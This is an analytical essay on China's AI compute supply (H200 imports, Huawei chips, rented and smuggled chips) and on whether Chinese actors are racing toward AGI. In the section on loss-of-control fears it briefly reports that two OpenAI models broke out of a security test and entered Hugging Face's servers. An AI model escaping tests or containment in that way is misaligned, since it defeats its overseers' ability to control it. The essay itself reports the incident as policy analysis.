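Erich Grunewald, who helped produce an earlier estimate of chip smuggling, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 150,000 to 600,000. For comparison, he noted that OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, would hold more than 300,000. His forecast excludes rented chips.

A B300 is about as fast as a B200 at 8-bit arithmetic, so his forecast comes to around 800,000 H100-equivalents.

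| Channel | Forecast share | Forecast, H100-equivalents | Estimates from later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal H200 imports | 60% | 480,000 | Under 100,000 |
| Huawei's Chinese production | 25% | 200,000 | 880,000 |
| Smuggled chips, and Ascends made illegally abroad | 15% | 120,000 | Unknown |

The H200 figure looked reasonable at the start of the year. The US had begun to license sales, and Tom's Hardware's *Jensen says Nvidia has received orders from Chinese customers for H200 GPUs* reported that Chinese authorities had given ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent permission to buy more than 400,000. But US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in April that Nvidia had not sold any, according to BGR's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims The Company Now Has 'Zero Percent' Market*. BGR's *Nvidia Finally Breaks Back Into The Chinese Market, But There's A Catch* reported that the first 20,000 arrived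 in August, for use only in Hong Kong.

By early November, about 600,000 Nvidia H200 chips were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* cites people who said several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. Republic World's *Nvidia Stops Shipping US-Approved H200 AI Chips To China* says Nvidia then reported $2.4 billion of licensed sales to China for the quarter ending October 25 and said it had stopped shipping H200s there.

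IFP, a Washington think tank, put the price offered to Chinese buyers at $27,000 a chip. At that price, $2.4 billion in revenue would equal about 89,000 chips. This is a rough upper limit, because Financial Express's *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* warns that the revenue includes other products, and a sale doesn't prove that a chip crossed the border. The estimate is also far below the reported stockpile of 600,000 chips, which would be worth about $16 billion at the same price. Either most of those chips were still unsold or the reported stockpile is too large.

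Grunewald expected the HBM shortage to hold Huawei back. It did, but Huawei kept making chips by putting slower memory in half of them. Epoch AI's estimate of 880,000 for Huawei's production is based on the chips' peak speed, which they won't reach in practice. Still, if smuggling was close to Grunewald's forecast, China acquired around 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 430,000 B300-equivalents. That total is well within his interval, even though he was wrong about the two largest channels by a factor of four or more.

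Grunewald's mistake about the H200 was mainly about Chinese government policy. Chinese companies wanted the chips so much that the unofficial price of an eight-chip server roughly tripled in a year, to more than six million yuan, but their government held the chips back because it did not want to rely more on American technology. An analyst who assumed that China would take every chip it could get would have made a larger mistake than Grunewald's. Beijing could reverse the decision quickly, and 600,000 H200s would add the equivalent of about two-thirds of Huawei's annual output.

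China's share of the world's compute probably fell in 2026. Nvidia alone was on course to add 23 million H100-equivalents to a world stock of about 20 million, so China would have needed more than 6 million by the end of the year to keep its 14 percent share. Adding Huawei's output and the H200s to Zakaria's total gives less than 4 million. Rental and smuggling would have had to more than double to make up the difference. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more than three million of a weaker Nvidia graphics card that American rules allow, which might narrow the gap.

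### Rented chips

Chinese companies can rent Nvidia chips in Malaysia, Singapore or the United States to train and run models. Cloud companies do not disclose how much computing power they rent to Chinese customers. Zakaria started from known projects, the largest of which is a ByteDance and Oracle cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor, and multiplied their total to allow for unknown ones. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) estimates between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The top of that range is more than three times Zakaria's estimate for all of China's compute.

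Delays in sending data to distant sites seem unlikely to prevent Chinese developers from using rented chips for large training runs, though Zakaria thought they would. During training, nearly all the traffic runs between chips inside the data centre, and developers in Beijing can wait an extra fraction of a second for a progress report. Chinese rules on sending users' data abroad are probably a bigger obstacle.

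Rented chips help Chinese developers keep up from month to month, but they would be a poor basis for a crash program because the American government can order cloud companies to cut customers off. In November 2026 it banned large rentals of chips that Chinese companies are not allowed to buy. By Zakaria's figures, such an order could have cut off more than a third of China's compute.

### Smuggled chips

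CNAS (2025) estimates that around 140,000 chips were smuggled into China in 2024, but its 90 percent range runs from fewer than 20,000 to almost 800,000. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) extends the estimate to the end of 2025 and gives a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Epoch AI estimated in two ways how much computing power has been smuggled into China. On the export side, it added up the diversions alleged in indictments and press investigations, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It then discounted doubtful cases and scaled the result up to account for undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers by how much each one sells, which gave a median of 700,000.

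Both methods are limited because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Epoch AI thinks the detection rate is between 10 and 80 percent. If investigators have found 100,000 smuggled chips, the total would be 125,000 at a detection rate of 80 percent and a million at 10 percent.

Customs records can partly check estimates of chip smuggling. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the difference consistent with about $3 billion worth of smuggled chips. This comparison covers only one route, and it would miss chips that smugglers misdeclared in both countries.

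### The Megaspeed case

About 40 percent of the diversion that Epoch AI listed, 111,000 H100-equivalents, comes from Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that runs data centres in South-East Asia. Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips by November 2025, but Nvidia catalogued equipment equal to only about 86,000 chips at Megaspeed's sites. The other 50,000 may have gone to China, or they may have been in storage or at sites that Nvidia did not inspect. Epoch AI allows that Megaspeed may have diverted none.

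Reuters later obtained internal records of $13.3 billion in Megaspeed deals from 2024 and 2025. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed's US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) explains that this total mixes contracts, deposits, loans and linked transactions, so it isn't the value of chips delivered. Two of the largest entries cover 1,055 systems for Alibaba's Singapore unit, at about $3.5 million per system. If these are Nvidia's 72-chip racks, as the price suggests, they would contain about 76,000 chips, equivalent to about 190,000 H100s.

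According to Mint's *Nvidia Blackwell's $3.6 billion deals*, the records do not show who used the computing power or whether any hardware entered China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Alibaba says its unit never diverted chips in violation of American rules. The systems count as rented if Alibaba used them in Malaysia, and as smuggled if someone moved them to China. An analyst who estimates rental from contracts and smuggling from missing chips could easily count the same systems twice.

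Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had previously said there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", as Quartz reported. But on December 3, 2026, he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He did not believe that Megaspeed was responsible, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'I need to be more careful'* (2026). The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports him as saying that Nvidia had found no proof against Megaspeed but was still investigating, and that it had stopped selling to the company after some of Nvidia's inspections were blocked. Huang had been in a relationship with Megaspeed's former head, so he was not a disinterested witness.

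His admission confirms that smuggling happens, which few analysts doubted, but it hardly narrows the estimates. In *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*, McGuire (2026) complains that Huang would not say how many chips went to Megaspeed. Even Nvidia's sales records might not show the full number, because Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers after Nvidia cut it off in June 2025. McGuire wants investigators to trace the chips to individual data centres in South-East Asia. Until they do, the smuggled total could plausibly be half or twice Epoch AI's median estimate.

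### Electricity and construction

Electricity is where China has a clear advantage. *The Mirror Scarcity 镜像稀缺* (2026) puts China's generating capacity at about 3,400 gigawatts, two and a half times the American total. China added 370 gigawatts in 2024, mostly solar and wind, which produce well below their full capacity on average. Morgan Stanley expects American data centres and other users to be 47 gigawatts short by 2028.

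Horinger's computing equipment draws 170 megawatts and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s. At that ratio, equipment matching the computing power of all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 would draw about 42 gigawatts, a little over 1 percent of China's generating capacity. China therefore has enough electricity to run inefficient chips, which removes one of the main drawbacks of Huawei's hardware. But electricity can't replace chips that Huawei is unable to make. China's electricity advantage would become much more important if Chinese chip production grew rapidly, or if power shortages left American chips idle.

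Huawei's Horinger site gives little support to the idea that Chinese companies build AI data centres unusually fast. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) dates the site's construction from satellite images. Workers began clearing land in October 2023, the first building opened in June 2025 and two more opened in May and August 2026. Even then, the site had less computing power than Colossus 1, an earlier SpaceX site, had in September 2024. A shortage of chips may have slowed the work, so this one site can't show how fast Chinese companies could build with enough chips.

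Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, has reportedly opened a one-gigawatt data centre without any Nvidia chips. At Horinger's ratio, filling it would take about 480,000 H100-equivalents, more than half of Huawei's output for 2026. The one-gigawatt figure is probably the power the site may eventually draw.

### Huawei's plans and the efficiency argument

Huawei plans to double the speed of its chips in each of the next two generations, in 2027 and 2028. By 2030 it intends to stack layers of logic, because SMIC cannot make smaller transistors. Epoch AI still expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until 2030, because Nvidia plans stacked chips with much smaller transistors for 2028.

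Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030 under optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory chips. That is at most 18 percent of what Epoch expects Nvidia to make in 2028, but nearly as much as the whole world had at the end of 2025. In this scenario, China would lose a race decided by who has more compute, but if AGI needs only a fixed amount, having less would delay China by just a few years.

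Other writers doubt that chip counts matter so much. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that Chinese chips and models that need less compute are already changing the balance. The food-delivery company Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese chips. China AI Dispatch takes this as a sign that thrifty companies have learned from scarcity to do without imports, though Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* leaves open whether Meituan's claim is technically plausible. If the claim is right, the failure of DeepSeek's run on Ascend chips is weak evidence of what Chinese hardware can do now.

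DeepSeek's V3 is the usual example of efficiency. Its final training run took 2.79 million chip-hours, which a cluster of 50,000 similar chips could complete in under three days. In testimony to Congress in 2025, Gregory Allen objected that this figure leaves out hundreds of earlier experiments. He saw some merit in the view that export controls had failed to restrain Chinese AI, but rejected the conclusion that developers no longer need large numbers of advanced chips.

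Allen's argument is stronger. A small share of China's chips is enough to train one good model, so China could release a strong model even if its national total is low. The total does limit how many ideas laboratories can test, how many customers they can serve and how large their biggest training runs can be. The limit on training runs gets tighter over time. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found that the compute used to train the most notable models had grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that growth continues, a cluster just large enough to train such a model today will have about a sixteenth of the compute needed in two years. Chinese developers can offset some of that shortfall with better methods, but American laboratories can use the same methods on far more chips.

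## What China's government, companies and army are trying to do

In the autumn of 2026, Chinese officials left hundreds of thousands of Nvidia chips waiting in Hong Kong, which a government racing to build AGI would be unlikely to do. But one decision isn't enough to show what China's many competing organisations want.

In early 2025, ChinaTalk presented the evidence as a debate between two invented characters, a Believer who thinks China is racing the United States to AGI and a Skeptic who doubts it. The editors sided with the Skeptic, mainly because of the evidence about the government. They warned that the answer could change, and some of that evidence now looks different.

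### How to weigh a Chinese document

A decision by the Party's Central Committee or the State Council binds every ministry and province. A single ministry has authority over far fewer people, and a professor writing in a newspaper has none. *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* (Matt Sheehan, 2024) traces one phrase from an advisory committee to the top leadership. In September 2021, an expert committee at the science ministry wrote that AI should always stay under human control, which revealed little about the leadership's views. In October 2023, Xi Jinping put almost the same words into his Global AI Governance Initiative, making them a principle of the top leaders.

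Where a phrase appears in a document can also help show what it means. In July 2024, the Central Committee held its Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social policy for years ahead, and called for a system to supervise AI safety. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so the leaders might have meant censorship. Sheehan concluded that they meant large dangers to the public, because they had put the clause beside food and drug safety, biosecurity and disaster relief, and had dealt with AI-generated content elsewhere.

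Party newspapers usually explain a new slogan in the weeks after it appears. After the plenum, an official explainer mentioned jobs, privacy and international relations, while an opinion article in People's Daily, the Central Committee's newspaper, called for research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan thought the leaders were worried but wasn't sure exactly what about.

Speeches to foreigners deserve less weight. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said that China would not engage in "unrestrained international competition", but a government that was racing would also say this to avoid alarming its rivals. The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) quotes Xi calling AI development a "symphony of international cooperation". The quietness of the debate within China is also hard to interpret. Wang (2026) argues in *The Missing Resistance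 in China’s AI Debate* that it results from state control rather than agreement.

How a government uses its money and chips is better evidence of its aims than what it says, but only if a government racing to build advanced AI would use them differently from one that isn't. China put $47 billion into the third round of its semiconductor fund. It might have done so to reach AGI, to build weapons or to stop depending on American suppliers, so the fund is little evidence for any one of these aims over the others.

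Beijing's decision to block Nvidia chips is more informative. A government racing to AGI might block them one time in ten, and a government that puts self-reliance first might do so half the time. On those guesses, the odds that Beijing is racing should fall to a fifth of what they were, so an analyst who began at 50 percent should end at about 17 percent. The guesses would have to be badly wrong for the decision to be evidence of a race.

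### One term with two meanings

At a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders, called for the development of 通用人工智能, a term that can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Believer argues that the leaders must have discussed human-level AI, because everyone was talking about it after ChatGPT. The Skeptic points to a People's Daily article from a couple of months later, which cited the meeting and contrasted general-purpose AI with AI built for a single task. Its author wrote that general-purpose AI was still in its "early stages".

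The industry ministry evidently did not read the phrase as an order from the Politburo to match American laboratories. It made AGI a focus of a funding round, along with humanoid robots, brain-computer interfaces and the metaverse. The projects it described were to have data centres with 1,024 chips by 2025, when American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

The Fifteenth Five-Year Plan, which covers 2026 to 2030, is harder to explain this way. It commits China to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence". When the plan came out in March 2026, hundreds of millions of people were already using general-purpose chatbots. Officials would hardly need to explore paths to something that already existed, so they probably meant a more ambitious technology. Transformer takes the cautious wording to mean that the government has not settled on any method.

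A Chinese speaker can also use "AGI" to mean human-level AI without meaning the kind of AI Americans fear. Zeng Yi, a prominent researcher on AI ethics, told China Daily in February 2026 that AGI is an information-processing tool that approaches or reaches human intelligence. He attributed the frightening qualities, such as a will of its own and behaviour people can't understand, only to superintelligence. Analysts therefore can't tell from a correct translation alone whether an official expects AGI to bring a decisive strategic advantage.

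### What the state has ordered

The 2017 plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 had less funding than its wording suggested. According to the Skeptic, the government spent about $300 million on its AI "megaproject" and divided it among dozens of small research projects. At the time, officials were mostly interested in facial recognition, surveillance, self-driving cars and factory automation.

The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council issued in 2025, is the main guide to current policy. Transformer found no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. The State Council wanted adoption of AI agents and smart devices to exceed 70 percent by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030, according to OhmyNews' *AI를 심판하는 미국, AI를 출근시킨 중국*. The National Development and Reform Commission, the state planning agency, has compared AI to the steam engine and electricity, which suggests it sees AI as a technology for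 every industry rather than a weapon that one country owns.

Chinese leaders now care much more about AI than they did when ChinaTalk published its debate and its editors described AI as one priority among many. In September 2026, Sheehan told Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, that AI had become "far and away" the technology they care about most. He still thought Xi saw it as a way to improve a huge number of industries. He added that Americans judge each new result by whether it brings AGI closer, while Chinese leaders have not taken AGI as their starting point.

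Official figures can also overstate how widely AI has been adopted. Xinhua's *China's AI evolving fast from pilot to application* (2026) cites the planning agency's figure of more than 80 percent "penetration" in key industries. 24 Chasa's *Основният сектор на индустрията за изкуствен интелект в Китай надхвърли 1,2 трилиона* gives the industry ministry's figure, which is that just over 30 percent of large industrial companies use AI. The two agencies must be counting different things, and an industry may count as penetrated if a few of its firms use AI somewhere in their operations.

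Minval Politika's *Скрытое преимущество США в сфере ИИ*, which summarises a Foreign Affairs article, describes small hospitals that tried to use DeepSeek and found they had no computer systems to collect the data. Many rural clinics still keep paper records. Zilan Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, complains that analysts keep mistaking the ambitions in Chinese policy documents for results. The slow spread of AI doesn't show that China's leaders aren't trying to spread it, but it could give them a reason to change course if the promised growth doesn't appear.

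On October 9, 2026, the Party and the State Council issued guidelines on advanced technology, a high-ranking document because both bodies issued it jointly. The Standard's *China vows to curb tech bubbles, keep AI risks in check* reports that the guidelines call for using the "new nationwide system", which concentrates state-led effort on a few technical goals, to speed up landmark products. In early 2025, ChinaTalk's editors had found no sign of a nationwide effort to concentrate resources on AGI, so the guidelines are slight evidence for the Believer.

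But the products named in the guidelines include cars, phones and humanoid robots, and the leaders threatened to punish officials who lose large sums through "blind investment". Officials who could lose their jobs over a bad investment have good reason to avoid backing an enormous data centre meant to produce AGI.

That threat was directed partly at local governments, which announce AI projects to compete for companies and for the central government's approval. Beijing, Anhui and Guangdong launched AGI initiatives after the Politburo meeting and pooled some computing power and data, but their detailed plans were about health care, city management, government services and self-driving cars. Chongqing's new five-year AI plan favours robots and AI agents for particular industries. An analyst who adds up these announcements could mistake competition between local governments for a national programme.

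### Control and the fear of losing it

Chinese regulators have been willing to slow AI companies down. Baidu showed its ERNIE chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months to open it to the public while the Cyberspace Administration finished its rules and granted a licence. The Skeptic thinks this shows that Beijing puts control and stability ahead of speed. It does show that for public releases, but the licence only covers chatbots offered to the public, so a company could train a much stronger model and use it for its own research while it waits.

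Until recently, most official warnings about AI concerned what people might do with it. In July 2026, at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, Xi himself called for monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI "always remains under human control", as ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* reports. That month, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a security test and entered the servers of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models. In *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, published on the website of the Party's theory journal *Qiushi*, Zhong (2026) treated loss of control as a real risk, blamed weak American regulation and said the answer was certainly not to stop developing AI.

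*Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) describes a mid-November article in *Qiushi* warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Some readers took the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and it did not call for a slowdown.

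The usual test is whether later texts repeat the new language. On December 1, People's Daily published *加快构建安全可控的人工智能发展体系* by Zhang (2026), the head of a provincial research academy. Zhang lists systems getting out of control alongside deepfakes and misuse of data, but does not repeat the warning about survival. He wants close monitoring and a human backstop for high-risk systems, and lighter rules for the rest. By early December, the leadership had changed its language but not its instructions.

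The Believer would also find some support in the *Qiushi* article. People only need to worry about AI escaping control if they believe it could become very powerful. If Party theorists now discuss an intelligence explosion, they have met the idea that Aschenbrenner expected to make them take AI seriously. They might respond with caution, but according to an old Party saying, failing to develop is the greatest threat to security. Sheehan thinks this view keeps the goal of catching up near the top of the agenda.

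Scientists have argued for caution longer than officials have. Gao Wen, who once briefed the Politburo on AI, co-wrote a 2021 paper arguing that an intelligence explosion would end in catastrophe by default. Zeng told People's Daily (2026) that slowing down slightly would be better than rushing humanity into irreversible danger. Chinese researchers were publishing 50 to 60 AI safety papers a month by mid-2026, up from a couple a month in 2023, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Nathan Goes to China*.

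In 2024, Sheehan said that founding a national safety institute would be a strong signal of official concern. China's counterpart to the Western institutes, the China AI Safety and Development Association, appeared in February 2025. Leading experts built it themselves (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*), so it is weaker evidence of official concern than a new regulator with legal powers would be.

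### Founders, doubters and scientists

Several founders say they want to build AGI. Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek has called it the company's destination, and Yang Zhilin of Moonshot has called it the only meaningful thing to do in the next ten years. Founders have a motive to say this to investors, but AGI was not the easiest pitch for Liang, who has complained that Chinese investors want quick profits. A leaked transcript from May 2026 shows that he was just as committed to AGI in a closed meeting with investors.

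In early 2025, Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, gave a commercial reason for building AI that could do most human work. He said it would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up about half of the world's economic output. AI SnackBytes' *While US Is Chasing AGI, China is Building ASI (aka AI Plus)* quotes him as saying later that year that AGI now looked certain and was only a starting point for a superintelligence that improves itself. CSET's *China is starting to talk about AI superintelligence* (2025) presents this as a challenge to the belief that China cares only about practical uses of AI. Alibaba sells cloud computing, so Wu benefits if customers expect to need much more of it.

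Robin Li of Baidu disagrees, and has said that today's most powerful AI is far from AGI and that nobody knows how to get there. 01.AI, a start-up founded by the investor Kai-Fu Lee, has backed away from building its own large models.

China's AI companies earn money in different ways. Alvin Graylin notes in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that Z.ai makes more than 60 percent of its revenue by installing models on business customers' own machines, while MiniMax makes about 70 percent by selling access abroad. He thinks these companies compete with one another far more than they coordinate. He also says that Chinese officials had little idea of what DeepSeek had achieved before it became famous in January 2025. If so, DeepSeek was probably not part of a state project.

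Since early 2025, the companies' talk has changed more than the government's. Z.ai wants its next model to be fully self-training, and Tencent's chief AI scientist has described recursive self-improvement, or AI that automates AI research, as "a very plain idea". Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, who calls himself an outlier, told Thompson that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He thinks they see themselves as fast followers who can borrow American solutions to safety problems. jacquesthibs' impression is that the firms expect human-level AI but don't yet expect anything far beyond it, although Wu clearly does.

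Many senior Chinese scientists want AGI but doubt the American approach to building it. Zhu Songchun, who runs the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, doubts that ever larger language models will lead to AGI. He and Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, think that real AGI must be embodied, meaning it has to learn by acting in the physical world. In an essay that Thompson quotes, Qian says that Chinese researchers tend to imagine AGI arriving slowly through robots, while Americans imagine a sudden explosion in software. She suspects that each side favours the approach that suits its resources, since China has factories but too few chips.

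Someone who looks only for giant data centres could therefore miss a Chinese attempt at AGI. In December 2026 the industry ministry said it would encourage research into brain-inspired AI and world models, which learn to predict how their surroundings will change. But a scientist who expects slow progress through robots has little reason to think that whoever is six months ahead will win everything. Expert opinion can also change quickly. Gao described AGI as a distant possibility in July 2024, but seven months later he wrote that the world was passing from weak AI to strong AI.

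### What companies and investors spend

In early 2025, the Skeptic's strongest figures were about spending. Alibaba had promised to spend 380 billion yuan on cloud and AI equipment over three years, which was more than it had spent in the previous decade but far less than its American counterparts were spending.

| Company | Period | Capital or AI spending |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 2024 | $77.8 billion |
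| Microsoft | 2024 | $75.6 billion |
| Google | 2024 | $52.6 billion |
| Alibaba | 2025 pledge, yearly average | $17.5 billion |
| ByteDance | 2026 plan | up to $70 billion |
| Tencent | second quarter of 2026 | about $8 billion |
| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together | 2026 plans | $650 billion |

Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, by Kyle Chan, gives the American total for 2026 and argues that Chinese companies compete on efficiency, adoption and physical products. The Chinese figures for 2026 come from OhmyNews. If Tencent spends at the same rate all year and Alibaba keeps to its original pledge, they and ByteDance will spend about $120 billion, a little under a fifth of the American total. This estimate is probably high, because ByteDance's figure is a maximum.

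The Skeptic said that no Chinese investor was willing to make a large bet. That was fair in early 2025 but is no longer true of ByteDance, whose planned spending for 2026 is close to what Amazon spent in 2024. Alibaba has also decided to sell HK$80 billion of new shares and spend all the proceeds on AI infrastructure.

However, these companies may simply be meeting demand. People and businesses used ByteDance's Doubao models almost three times as much in June 2026 as at the end of 2025. A company with usage growing that fast would need many more chips even if nobody there believed in AGI.

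The Chinese founders who talk most about AGI run start-ups, which have the least money to pursue it. Early in 2025, investors valued OpenAI at $300 billion and Anthropic at $61.5 billion, while no major Chinese AI start-up with outside investors was worth more than $3.3 billion. By 2026, Z.ai had raised about $2 billion, including from its stock market listing, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. DeepSeek had about a twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025.

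Investors' beliefs about AGI have changed with the news. Allen Zhu, a well-known venture capitalist, called AGI enthusiasts delusional in 2024 but said in February 2025 that DeepSeek was "almost" making him believe in AGI.

The Believer's largest sum was a Bank of China programme worth 1 trillion yuan, or about $140 billion, over five years. That is $28 billion a year, while the backers of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre project, intended to spend $100 billion a year. The bank's money also has to cover robots, drones, new materials and biomanufacturing. State bankers tend to prefer proven technologies, so little of the money is likely to reach anything as speculative as AGI research.

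### The armed forces and the security services

Chinese military planners have for years expected AI to change warfare. The government's 2019 defence white paper stated that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon". In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy of Georgetown University examined nearly 350 public AI contracts that Chinese military units and state defence companies had awarded in 2020. The buyers mostly wanted autonomous vehicles, surveillance and reconnaissance tools, software that predicts when repairs are needed, and equipment for electronic warfare. Although these contracts are good evidence of ordinary needs, they are old and exclude anything secret, so they reveal little about any hidden programme.

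More recent military writing often expresses worry about American AI. *Американският изкуствен интелект може да унищожи китайските ядрени ракети*, a Bulgarian summary of a New York Times investigation, describes a review of more than 100 studies by Chinese civilian and military researchers. Some of the researchers fear that AI will help American forces find and destroy China's nuclear missiles in a crisis, leaving China unable to strike back. China has about 620 warheads, while the United States has about 1,800 deployed on missiles and bombers and thousands more in storage. Researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences worry that American commanders using AI would decide faster and leave their opponents less time to react.

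The armed forces have a strong reason to want better AI, and it doesn't depend on AGI. Chinese military institutes are studying whether AI can protect China's nuclear forces. Other researchers warn that commanders may trust automated assessments too much in a crisis. If American AI started to threaten China's missiles, generals would have a powerful argument for a crash programme, and they might persuade leaders who had cared mostly about factories.

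Graylin thinks militaries benefit more from a model they have tested, certified and built into their operations than from the newest one. American certification can take more than a year. He believes Chinese agencies face far fewer delays. If he is right, China's armed forces could benefit from AI even while the country trails at the frontier.

The security services buy AI for their own purposes. RAND's *The Future of China’s Internal Security Apparatus*, by Rinaldi and Mei, draws on journals and planning documents from China's police, paramilitary and intelligence bodies. These officials want AI to detect corruption, watch people they consider sensitive and warn of unrest early. The Ministry of Public Security has built the most extensive systems, including profiles of the whole population, while other agencies have narrower tools. The agencies are far from being a single actor with a single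 plan, and they bought AI partly to get around the divisions among them.

Security officials also see AI as a danger to the Party. Business Standard's *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability* (2026) reports that Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, fears that hostile use of AI could endanger political and ideological security. In Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026), Fu Xiaoqiang, who heads a think tank linked to the intelligence services, worries about deepfakes and manipulation and calls for faster lawmaking and tighter central leadership. Both men would probably support strict control of AI at home, but neither has an obvious reason to oppose the Party having a more powerful model.

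### Race or diffusion?

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission treated the race as a fact in November 2024. The top recommendation in its annual report was that Congress fund a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, with long-term contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies.

People who share the commissioners' view can argue that Chinese documents wouldn't reveal a crash programme, because a government would hide one. Graylin, who rejects the idea of a single decisive race, accepts that the state can direct private companies when it thinks vital interests are at stake. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, which suggests that some officials already see them as strategic assets.

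Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke argue in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers doubt that AGI is imminent and think current methods probably won't be enough to reach it. They say the top leaders have never made AGI a national priority and want AI to help move the economy away from cheap exports. They conclude that the real race to AGI is among American companies. Sheehan and Chan reach similar views of the government by studying its policies.

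*Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) gives a version of the diffusion view that omits most of this detail, describing China as "obsessed with state control and adoption". That description fits the planning agency and the security services quite well, but it doesn't fit Liang or Yang. In *China's AI Strategy*, the scholar Di Dongsheng expects America's AI bubble to burst, while the editor who introduces his essay in English thinks Xi has an equally messianic belief that AI can fix China's problems. If the editor is right, Xi might not be satisfied with uses such as chatbots in hospitals.

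Much of the disagreement is about which actors count. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and Alibaba are in a race in the sense that they are trying to build the most capable AI they can, and the case for this is stronger than it was in early 2025. The evidence is against a race in the sense of a state that has made AGI its overriding goal and is paying for it. China's leaders have spread their money over many industries, threatened officials who take big risks and restricted their companies' access to the best chips they could buy. Around 5 to 10 percent is a reasonable estimate of the chance that they had secretly ordered a crash programme by December 2026.

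The diffusion camp's evidence is a weaker guide to the next two years, because most of it comes from plans that officials drafted before AI models began to prove famous theorems and break out of security tests. Xi could change the priority at a single meeting.

### Signs that would change the verdict

ChinaTalk's editors said they would change their minds if the government or major investors began to centralise resources sharply and also changed their tone in public.

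| Sign of a state race to AGI | What outsiders might see | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Central pooling of chips | Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent hand over capacity, or cloud customers suddenly lose service | No public evidence |
| A secret national laboratory | Leading researchers stop publishing and travelling, and a huge site has no named owner | No public evidence, though secrecy is the point |
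| A rush for foreign chips | Officials approve every Nvidia chip they can get | The opposite, with H200s held in Hong Kong |
| A high-ranking order | The Politburo defines AGI as human-level AI and sets a deadline or a budget | The Five-Year Plan only says to explore paths |
| An end to open models | Companies stop publishing weights at the same time | Regulators discussed limits, but Moonshot published weights in November |

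Pooling chips would be the most convincing sign, because the government would have to take them from companies that are using them to serve customers. Those companies would visibly lose business, which officials would be unlikely to accept just for propaganda. Pooling would also be fairly hard to hide, since thousands of engineers and customers would notice.

A secret laboratory is harder to detect, but a halt in publications can hint at one. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov guessed that the Americans were working on an atomic bomb because their scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission. Analysts could watch for the same change among the best-known researchers at DeepSeek or the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. One person stopping would mean little, since companies also keep secrets from competitors, but it would be alarming if twenty people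 from rival companies stopped publishing in the same month.

Some dramatic-looking developments would be weak evidence that China is racing to build AGI. Founders will probably keep promising AGI, provinces will open more "AGI" parks, and ByteDance may spend more next year simply because more people use its chatbot. All of this would be just as likely if China were prioritizing diffusion, the spread of AI through its economy.

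Analysts should also watch for signs that Beijing is becoming more cautious. The clearest sign would be a rule requiring companies to get permission to train very powerful models, not just to release chatbots to the public. Officials could also give the AI Safety and Development Association, or a new regulator, the legal power to stop a dangerous model inside a company. Either step would show that the warnings in *Qiushi* had become policy, and would slow Chinese developers somewhat.

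## Predicting how China reacts to American moves

Knowing exactly what China's leaders wanted in December 2026 would not be enough to decide whether the United States should race, because every race argument recommends an American action, such as building faster or selling fewer chips, and people in China will respond to it. In 2022, for example, an analyst could have correctly reported that Chinese developers depended on Nvidia. If a ban on Nvidia's best chips then drove those developers to Huawei, the report would have been a poor guide to the ban's effects.

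### The security dilemma

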